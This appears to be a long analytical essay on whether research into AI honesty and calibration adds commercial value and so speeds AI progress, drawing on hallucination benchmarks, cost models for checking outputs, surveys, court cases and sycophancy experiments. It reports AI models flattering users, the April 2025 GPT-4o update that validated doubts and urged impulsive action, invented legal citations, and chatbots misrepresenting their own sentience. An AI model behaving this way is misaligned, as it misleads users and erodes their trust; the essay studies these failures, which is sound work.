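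The score of 40 depends on abstaining from the right questions. If the first model abstained from 40 questions at random, it would get about 36 answers right and 24 wrong, and score −36. If it stated 60 per cent confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never reach the 75 per cent threshold, so it would have to abstain from every question and would score zero.

So a model also has to tell its good answers from its bad guesses, an ability that RMS calibration error does not measure. Hendrycks and Woodside's division has no separate category for this ability. If we count it as part of calibration, calibration becomes much more valuable to users but also looks more like a cognitive skill.

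Kalai and colleagues give an example that supports Hendrycks's view. A program with a small database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but nobody would call it intelligent. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. But the example program avoids errors by answering hardly anything. Developers want a model that answers most questions and abstains from the few it would get wrong, which is much harder to build.

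### Hallucination rates in leading models

On AA-Omniscience, the factual test by Jackson and colleagues, a model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it didn't get right. The website Live in the Future lists rates for three models that were among the strongest in the first half of 2026:

| Model | Wrong answer when it lacked the right one | Abstained instead |
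|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 64% |

All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the best systems available in December 2026. They do show how much models of similar general ability can differ in their tendency to guess. Live in the Future gives the three similar overall intelligence scores, between 57 and 60, yet GPT-5.5 was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.7 to guess when it lacked the answer.

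GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 37 wrong and abstained on 6. A model with the same knowledge and Claude's hallucination rate would have got about 15 wrong and abstained on 28. If each error lost 3 points, GPT-5.5 would score about −54 and the more cautious model about 11.

The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 also supports Hendrycks's division. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, with a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. GPT-5.5 gave about 12 fewer wrong answers. The whole improvement came from answering more questions correctly, since GPT-5.5 was slightly less likely to abstain when it lacked the correct answer. The two results come from different reasoning settings, so small differences mean little. But the hallucination rate did not clearly fall, as it should have if greater accuracy automatically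 brought better abstention.

### Calibration and the money route

The division works well as a reply to the direct route in the case of honesty. Models can be accurate and dishonest, larger models don't lie less, and Chen and colleagues reduced deception with methods that probably taught the models little. The division also works for calibration, as long as calibration doesn't include the skill of recognizing one's own doubtful answers.

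It is a much weaker reply to Christiano, who said that confident falsehoods keep companies from using AI. Most such falsehoods aren't lies. A legal assistant that invents a citation because it is guessing may be honest in Hendrycks's sense. Honesty training wouldn't fix that, but better calibration could, and Hendrycks classes calibration as a safety goal. His rule therefore permits some of the work that Christiano expected customers to pay for.

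Of the two models given 100 questions, the more cautious one is wrong in about 8 per cent of the answers it gives, compared with 40 per cent for the other. A law firm could send the 40 questions it leaves unanswered to a junior lawyer and spend less time checking the rest. The firm therefore has a reason to buy the cautious model, even though it has no more legal knowledge and its general ability hasn't changed. Some customers may prefer a model that always sounds sure, which would reduce this commercial advantage. OpenAI's confessions could be valuable in the same way, because a company could have staff review only the work in which the model reports a fault.

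Research can therefore pass Hendrycks's test for general capabilities and still make models worth more, as stated in premise M2 of the money route. His remaining defence is that the commercial effect on AI progress is very small. Dividing truthfulness into three parts gives no evidence for or against that claim, which depends on how much buyers will pay for fewer errors and what AI companies do with the money.

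## What fewer errors are worth to buyers

Buyers can protect themselves from a model's errors by checking its output, so the amount they would pay for fewer errors depends on how much checking costs them. M2, the premise that more reliable and honest models are worth more, can therefore be true even if the added value is very small for some customers.

### When a buyer can stop checking

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' emails. A correct reply is worth V = $10 to the company, a wrong reply that nobody notices costs it L = $100, and having an employee check a reply costs c = $4. Assume for now that the employee catches every error, and that the company throws the bad replies away and gets nothing for them. If the model is right with probability p, the average gain per reply is:

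without checking: pV − (1 − p)L

with checking: pV − c

| Accuracy | Without checking | With checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$1.00 | $5.00 | Check |
| 95% | $4.50 | $5.50 | Check |
| 99% | $8.90 | $5.90 | Don't check |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of errors but is worth only 50 cents a reply, because the employee would have caught those errors anyway. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent is worth $3.40 a reply, because the company no longer needs the employee to read the replies.

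The company should stop checking once the expected loss from errors, (1 − p)L, falls below c. At these prices, the threshold is an error rate of 4 per cent, or 96 per cent accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 cents a reply below that threshold and $1.10 above it. A buyer may therefore care little about years of steady improvement and then pay a lot for the last few points.

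Cheap checking limits how much reliability can be worth. If a check costs 50 cents, the company should check at all three levels of accuracy, and going from 95 to 99 per cent is worth only 40 cents a reply. A perfect model would be worth $10 a reply, only $1 more than the 95 per cent model. For a buyer who already checks everything, perfect reliability adds c + (1 − p)V, the cost of checking plus the value of the replies lost to errors. This helps explain why coding assistants, whose output programmers can test, became popular early.

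Expensive checking has the opposite effect. If a check costs $12, perhaps because it takes as long as writing the reply from scratch, the company would never check. At 90 per cent accuracy it would lose $1 per reply, so it wouldn't use the model, while at 95 per cent it would gain $4.50. Using the model becomes worthwhile at about 91 per cent. Christiano had this kind of blocked application in mind.

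Real employees also miss errors, especially when errors are rare and the work is dull. If the checker overlooks one error in five, checked use at 95 per cent accuracy is worth $4.50, the same as unchecked use. The company should then stop checking at 95 per cent instead of 96, and each percentage point of accuracy below that is worth 30 cents instead of 10. So the simple version of the model understates what reliability is worth to a company whose reviewers miss errors.

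### What a good warning is worth

The same prices can be applied to a model that has no more knowledge than before but expresses its uncertainty more openly. In the earlier example of two models given 100 questions, one answered every question and got 60 right, while the other abstained on 40 and got 55 right.

At $4 a check, the company should check every answer from either model. The model that always answers is then worth $600 − $400 = $200. The cautious model gives fewer right answers, but the company has only 60 answers to check, so the model is worth $550 − $240 = $310.

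A model can also answer every question and mark some answers as doubtful. Suppose the 95 per cent model marks 10 of every 100 replies, and four of its five errors are among them. If the company checks only the marked replies, it pays $40 for checking and loses $100 on the error that gets through. The 95 correct replies are worth $950, so the company nets $810, or $8.10 a reply.

Without the warnings, the best it could do was $5.50. Raising accuracy to 99 per cent would have increased that to $8.90. The warnings therefore provide about three-quarters of the benefit of that rise in accuracy, although the model gets no more replies right than before.

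As with abstention, this works only if the model marks the replies that are likely to be wrong. If it marked 10 replies at random, the company would do better to check every reply.

### What people do after they see errors

These sums show what a careful buyer should pay. A company could find out what buyers actually pay by selling two versions of the same model with different error rates and comparing the sales.

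*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports experiments that come fairly close to testing how buyers respond to errors. Participants chose whether to stake their bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. This suggests that visible errors can drive away more users than a calculation of losses would predict.

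But the participants were trying an unfamiliar forecasting tool, not a chatbot they used every day. More than a billion people now use AI, and most regular users must have seen it get something wrong. Errors therefore don't prevent mass use, which counts against a strong reading of M1, on which unreliability keeps people away from the product altogether.

This is less of a problem for M1 as stated, which is about particular tasks. A lawyer may use a chatbot to draft emails but refuse to let it file anything with a court. Figures for total use include her as a user but leave out those filings, so they can't show how much work people are holding back that they could give to a more reliable model.

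Sales figures for competing models are closer to the evidence M2 needs, but they are mixed. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Some of Anthropic's models also guessed much less often than OpenAI's on Jackson and colleagues' factual test. Someone who believes that honesty sells could cite these two facts together as support.

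Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called this poor growth by the company's own standards and linked it to a period when its models did poorly in practice compared with their rivals. He noted that people disliked three versions of Claude Opus, including Opus 4.7, one of the models that had guessed less than OpenAI's. If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, a low hallucination rate did not make up for other weaknesses.

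Neither episode is strong evidence. Mowshowitz also mentions a data retention problem with another model and a possible summer drop in AI use. Ramp's data cover only its own clients, and a company may choose Claude because it is good at coding. A more capable model usually does more tasks and makes fewer mistakes on the old ones, so its sales can't show which improvement customers paid for.

### Complaints about price

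Price could also explain what companies buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey. One in five said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and the share was highest in technology companies, at 25 per cent. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good "without the price tag".

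These customers can complain about the bill and still value reliability highly. In the email example, a supplier whose model is 99 per cent accurate can charge up to $3.40 more per reply than one whose model is 95 per cent accurate. If it charges $4 more, the company should buy the less accurate model and keep checking its replies. If two models make equally few errors, as Rogers thinks some do, the company should buy the cheaper one.

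Price sensitivity shows that the extra value is limited, and that a supplier can't collect all of it when competitors offer something similar. Most buyers haven't reached that limit yet. Sixty per cent of those surveyed expected their organizations to spend more on AI over the next year. Michael Chui, one of the report's authors, says that complex reasoning and software tasks benefit most from the leading models, and that organizations plan to pay for these models because they have proved useful. He emphasizes what the models can do more than how rarely they fail, though the two are hard to separate on long tasks.

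Ninety-two of the survey's respondents credited AI with at least 5 per cent of their organization's operating profit and described its value as significant. They were more likely than the others to say that their organization had worked out which outputs need a human check. The group is small, and well-run companies may simply do everything more carefully, but the result suggests that buyers can get substantial value from imperfect models by deciding where to look for errors.

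### What users and companies say about errors

Surveys about errors are much larger than the experiments and more direct than the sales figures, but they measure concern, which respondents can express without spending any money. The largest is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Saffron Huang and colleagues published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears about AI. Other copies of Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

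Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7 per cent of respondents, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent. The category covers invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking. One American complained that an assistant which sounds sure but is often wrong imposes "a permanent 'fact-check tax'", which is a fair description of c.

Huang and colleagues also looked for complaints anywhere in the interview and found that 37 per cent said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions. About four-fifths of those had experienced this themselves. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time with AI, while just under a fifth worried about losing time, for instance to checking its output.

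The results for lawyers are the most useful for judging M2. Nearly half had experienced unreliability first-hand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. Lawyers have a lot to lose from an error, and the simple model predicts that people in that position will keep using AI and check its output. Perhaps lawyers who use AI heavily just see more of both its benefits and its failures. Either way, their complaints did not mean they had stopped using it.

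Other findings in the study weaken the case that errors matter most to users. Respondents raised 2.3 concerns each on average, and for many, unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall, and 81 per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it.

All the respondents were active Claude users, so the study missed anyone who had tried AI, been misled and given up. That could make errors look less damaging than they are. On the other hand, the interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to the person's hopes or values, not what would persuade them to pay more. The quarter of people who named a fault would not necessarily all pay to remove it.

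Respondents to business surveys are closer to buying decisions. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed respondents at about 500 organizations who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in those areas. Of these, 74 per cent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 per cent said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using AI agents at full scale, far more than named technical limitations.

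That last figure comes closest to M1 of any in these surveys, because it concerns something companies are not yet doing. But "security and risk" is a broad category that would include an agent that leaks customer records or obeys instructions hidden in a document, as well as one that gets its facts wrong. The answer is therefore at least as much evidence for the commercial value of robustness against attack as for the commercial value of accuracy.

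Estimates of actual harm vary widely. Only about 8 per cent of the organizations reported an AI-related incident. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, 51 per cent of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of using it, and 30 per cent reported one from inaccuracy, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. The gap is most likely because of the wording. "Incident" suggests something serious enough to write up, while a "negative consequence" could be an afternoon spent correcting a report. Neither figure measures the damage in money, so neither can be used as a value for L.

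McKinsey also found that organizations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to credit AI with more than 5 per cent of their operating profit, and concluded that such spending helps to create value. But the causation could easily run the other way, since a company that makes a lot of money from AI has more to spend on managing it and more to lose if it goes wrong. McKinsey advises companies on responsible AI, which is another reason to want better evidence than a correlation.

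When surveys ask about goals instead of risks, errors are less prominent. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, cites a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Their leading measures of success were higher productivity, at 55 per cent, and lower costs, at 51 per cent. Futurum describes buyers as shifting their attention to reliability, but these measures are about output and expense. Fewer errors would help with both by reducing rework. On this view, a company buys reliability to save money and will accept a cheaper way to do so if it finds one.

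Official statistics, though older, give even less support to the idea that errors are the main obstacle. When the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses in late 2023 and early 2024, the most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to the business. Some of those owners may have meant that they couldn't trust it with their kind of work, but a hairdresser who gave that answer probably just had no use for it.

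### A share price, an airline and a court

People often cite three cases from the early years of chatbots as proof that false answers are expensive. The cases involve different kinds of loss, and only one fits M2 well.

On 8 February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after Reuters reported a mistake in an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard. The advertisement credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken such a picture years earlier. Christiano had singled out Google a few weeks before as a company that confident falsehoods were holding back, so the timing seems to confirm his view.

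The fall in the share price is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for fewer errors. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and investors were already asking whether Google had fallen behind. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a company's accounts, but its shares didn't fall comparably. Investors may have treated Bard's mistake as a sign of haste or weakness at Google. In any case, they were estimating Google's future profits, not how much customers would pay for a more accurate chatbot.

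The Air Canada case fits the model better. In November 2022, the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told him and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

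The sum is tiny, but the ruling affects who pays. If customers bear the cost of bad advice, a company's own L is close to zero and it has little reason to buy a better chatbot. Once the company is liable, its L includes the customer's loss. Checking isn't a practical alternative, since nobody at an airline reads a chatbot's replies before the customer does. The model predicts that reliability will be worth most in these conditions. However, the case isn't evidence about language models in particular, because the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out and the chatbot may have been a much simpler program.

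In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations when questioned. Courts have penalized many other lawyers for similar mistakes since then.

An error here can cause a large loss, but a lawyer can check a citation in a legal database in a minute or two. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI tools, and punished these two for failing in their duty to check. That duty remains however accurate the model becomes, so a careful lawyer can't stop checking, which would be the main benefit of better accuracy. A model that never invented cases would save her some time and a few wasted drafts.

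The remaining errors might also take longer to find. It takes a minute to discover that a cited case doesn't exist, and perhaps an hour to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument. As models stop making the obvious mistakes, c may rise for the rest, and so may the value of removing them.

### Companies' claims that safety sells

AI companies have an interest in persuading others of their view of what customers want. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, discussed the company's approach with the journalist Steven Levy in *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly*, a WIRED interview released in December 2025. A WIRED article, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, quotes her as saying, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" She said Anthropic had learned from its customers, more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies, that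 they want AI to do great things and also be reliable and safe.

Amodei's remark is evidence of what customers say they want, as reported by the seller. She is in a position to know what they tell Anthropic, but people often buy a less safe version of something if it is cheaper or more convenient, even though they rarely ask for one.

It also combines several things under the word "safe". A bank may want a model that invents fewer figures and not care whether it refuses to help with weapons. Some customers want fewer safeguards of the second kind. In the Anthropic study, 11.7 per cent of users complained that AI was too restricted, slightly more than the 10.8 per cent who complained of sycophancy.

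The US government is the most important example. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk, and the two sides were still in court over this in October.

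When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that month, it warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. So one part of its safety policy has already lost the company a very large customer and may put off others. This counts against the broader slogan that safety sells, but not against M2, which is about errors and falsehoods.

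A share filing deserves more weight than an interview, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in it. But companies also use these filings to list a wide range of possible risks, so a warning that sales might suffer doesn't mean the company expects them to. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's commitment to safety as a reason for its unusual structure, under which it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. This means the company may put safety ahead of profit, which would be odd to emphasize if safety always earned back its cost.

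According to the headline of Kahn's *Fortune* article, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, the company's emphasis on safety has helped it win over big business. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to present harms, including ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, some customers may have been buying a reputation for safety, which could reward a company for seeming careful without giving it much reason to reduce its error rate.

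An AI company that delays a release for safety can lose attention and investment to a competitor. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Anthropic decided to hold Claude back for more safety testing, and how ChatGPT came out about three months later and drew both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that waiting had been the right thing to do, because he wanted to avoid starting a race. People put up with ChatGPT's many false answers because it could do things they had never seen a computer do, so its early success did not come from a low error rate.

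By 2026, Anthropic was making a different case to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of its business plan is for its models to help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't achieve this. The plan depends mainly on general ability, but reliability also matters because Anthropic would be its own customer and could hand more of its research to models whose work its staff didn't have to check.

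## When buyers prefer confident or flattering answers

The company in the email example knew how much a wrong reply would cost. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel with their sister has no such figure, and may prefer a wrong answer to a right one. In such cases, improving honesty could make a product less attractive, and M2 would fail. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour.

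### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model instructed to treat their actions as justified or one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

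The experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one that told people they were in the wrong. It had no neutral version, so the results can't show whether flattery attracts users or criticism drives them away.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one impartial and one challenging, and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In another of their studies, people rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical information.

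Choosing a chatbot in an experiment costs nothing, so it doesn't show how much people would pay for one. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated this by asking 530 people in 52 countries to talk with four versions of a language model, without knowing which was which, and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers had trained two versions on preferences collected two years earlier, and people bid 33 and 43 cents a week more for these than for the untrained version.

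The training made the models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, but it also made their answers longer and more specific. Kirk and colleagues estimate that each point of sycophancy is associated with 2.25 extra points on a 100-point preference rating. Half a point would then explain about 1.1 of the 4 to 6 points by which the trained models led, and the gain in specificity would explain about twice as much. If the same proportions apply to the bids, the flattery added 8 or 9 cents a week. This figure is rough because the bids were hypothetical and the researchers didn't vary each trait separately.

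### More flattery than usual, and less

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, seem to find the opposite. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident about the choice they were leaning towards. Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and the researchers acted on the answer for a random 1 per cent of them.

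The extra flattery made the chatbot slightly less popular. People rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though the last result could easily be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy since 2024, which counts against the view that competition is pushing companies to make their models more flattering.

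But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and all 102 other models favoured the user's leaning too. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want. They didn't test a less flattering chatbot, which is what honesty research would produce.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the model's default behaviour. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the objective version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, versus 60 per cent for the default and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version. All four versions scored 53 or 54 per cent on a test of general knowledge.

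In a study of 200 people who discussed topics such as a four-day working week, participants rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. They also trusted the objective version less. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. The two papers therefore agree more than they first appear to. Users gain nothing from extra flattery, but they like a chatbot less when a developer removes some of the usual flattery.

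The objective version is a counterexample to both routes. It was much harder to talk out of a correct answer, but its general knowledge was no better and people liked it less. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Participants rated the chatbot after discussing contested opinions, so we can't tell whether they would have disliked it for defending a fact. Its instructions may also have made it colder. If people objected mainly to the tone, developers could make a model that disagrees warmly and lose few customers.

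In a separate study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the emails did not differ detectably between versions. An employer who judged the chatbots by the work staff produced with them would have had little reason to pay more for one version than another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards a model during reinforcement learning for several things, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For an update to GPT-4o, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

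The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

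OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who helped create InstructGPT, said in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

OpenAI's trial tested a real product with real users, so it is better evidence about customers than most laboratory studies. Those users favoured the more sycophantic model. The withdrawal is harder to interpret because OpenAI cited risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance, so it may have acted to prevent harm and not because flattery was losing it money. OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, whereas it had previously used tests for them mostly to track progress.

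When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it presented the new model as less sycophantic, but many users complained that it was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. Some customers evidently cared a great deal about the older model's manner. But they had also lost a familiar tool without warning, and GPT-5 had technical problems at launch.

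Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o without knowing which model they were using. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again, an effect almost four times as large as that of the added sycophancy. So for most users, improvements in a model can make up for less flattery. A developer that reduces flattery in the same release as it improves everything else may never notice that the reduction made the model less appealing.

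### Hedging and abstention

Admitting uncertainty also changes how people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

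All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the small differences mean little. The gap between 4 and 96 per cent is too big to be chance. People treated an unsure answer almost like no answer. That is sensible if most such answers are wrong, but if half are right, users ignore many correct answers, and a developer that trains its model to hedge honestly gets little credit for them.

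*Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports on Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who argues that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" even 30 per cent of the time. He also thinks the necessary changes could greatly increase costs. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI makers could do more to limit hallucinations but were putting speed and scale first.

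Two OpenAI models show what is at stake. Kalai and colleagues compare their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |

A user who never checks the answers sees 99 from o4-mini and only 48 from the newer model, so o4-mini looks twice as useful. Checking shows that 24 per cent of o4-mini's answers are right, compared with 46 per cent of the newer model's.

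Let V and L again be the value of a right answer and the cost of a wrong one, and let a be the cost of getting no answer. The cautious model gives 49 fewer wrong answers, 2 fewer right ones and 51 more non-answers, so it is the better choice when:

49L > 2V + 51a

If a right answer is worth $10 and a non-answer wastes 50 cents' worth of time, the cautious model is the better choice when an error costs more than about 93 cents. Errors cost more than that in almost any professional use. Someone settling an argument in a pub may lose nothing by being wrong, in which case the model that guesses is better.

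Xing's argument is therefore plausible for casual users but weak for professionals. Even for casual users, his 30 per cent figure is only illustrative. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and a cautious model would abstain much less often on everyday ones. Developers can also vary the stated confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose by customer, so that the same model guesses freely in a chat app and stays cautious in a law firm.

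Companies' behavior roughly fits this division. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained far more readily than GPT-5.5 on Jackson and colleagues' factual test, and Anthropic depends more on business customers than OpenAI does. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI also released the cautious model in the table.

### Honesty that buyers can't observe

Even buyers who want honesty may not pay for it if they can't tell whether they are getting it. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and one of their examples was car repair. The owner can tell that the car now runs, but not whether the part the mechanic replaced was broken.

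Suppose a chatbot recommends an insurance policy and conceals a cheaper one. If the customer buys the policy and nothing goes wrong, they may never find out. An invented court case is easier to detect because a lawyer can look it up.

The experiments suggest that people often miss sycophancy too. Cheng and colleagues found that participants frequently called the flattering chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the chatbot was sycophantic. Yet in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, by 2.32 standard deviations. This is probably because people can recognize heavy flattery when a questionnaire asks about it, but don't think to look for it when a chatbot is agreeing with them about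 their own lives.

Flattering answers can also cause harm that people would not connect with the product. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked with a neutral one. They still rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

Developers can lose the reward for honesty when customers can't tell which chatbots are honest. Suppose an honest chatbot is worth $20 a month more to a customer than a dishonest one and costs its developer $5 a month more to provide. If customers could see the difference, developers could charge enough extra for honesty to cover its cost. If they can't, they will pay only for the average, so when a share q of chatbots is honest, every developer can charge an extra 20q dollars. A dishonest developer charges the same as an honest one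 but saves the $5, so each developer does better by dropping honesty, whatever the others do. Once they have all dropped it, customers pay nothing extra, even though honesty is worth more to them than it costs to provide. George Akerlof described a similar failure in the used-car market in 1970.

The result changes if customers sometimes find out. Let d be the chance that they discover the dishonesty and F the amount the developer then loses per customer. Honesty pays when:

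dF > 5

If discovery costs the developer $100, honesty pays when the chance of discovery, d, is above 5 per cent. Customers notice many factual errors themselves, so d is high for those errors and the developer loses business over them. If a lie leaves no trace, d may be close to zero, and then even a ruinous cost of discovery, F, won't deter the developer.

Some falsehoods may increase use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to go on longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Deeply involved users may both prompt such claims and keep talking, so the claims may not be the cause. Longer conversations also don't always make money, since a subscriber on a fixed fee costs more to serve the longer they chat.

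The buyer and the user may also want different things. A shop that buys a sales chatbot from a developer may prefer one that doesn't mention a product's defects. Training the chatbot to refuse to mislead shoppers would make it less valuable to the shop, unless the shop feared being caught misleading them.

### Which honesty work sells

The most important buyers here are professionals who bear the consequences of errors and casual users who mostly don't. The experiments tested members of the public, so the entries for professionals are based on the arithmetic and on what businesses say they want.

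| Result of the work | Professional buyers | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer checkable falsehoods | Will pay | Will pay if they notice |
| Abstention on doubtful answers | Will pay if the model abstains on the right ones | May leave if it happens often |
| No more flattery than today's models give | May pay a little | Slightly prefer it |
| Less flattery than today's models give | Will pay if it improves results | Often like the product less |
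| Less concealed deception | Will pay if they can test for it | Have little reason to pay |

The money route mostly doesn't apply to work on concealed deception, or on reducing flattery below its usual level for casual users, because this work adds little that customers will pay for. That also means customers won't fund it. This could change if honesty became easier to see. If regulators or large buyers required scores on tests such as MASK, a low rate of lying would become a selling point, and M2 would apply.

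AI companies already fund some honesty research. OpenAI developed confessions, and Anthropic's automated researchers reduced deception in small models. The companies may fund this work partly because they use their own models for research, where a concealed failure could waste months. They would therefore benefit from better lie detection even if no outside customer paid for it.

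## From higher revenue to faster AI progress

A law firm might start paying for an AI legal assistant because the assistant has stopped inventing citations. Under premise M3 of the money route, that payment speeds up AI progress only if it adds to the AI company's revenue or encourages investors to put in more. The company then has to spend some of that money on research, and the research has to make AI reach some level of ability sooner.

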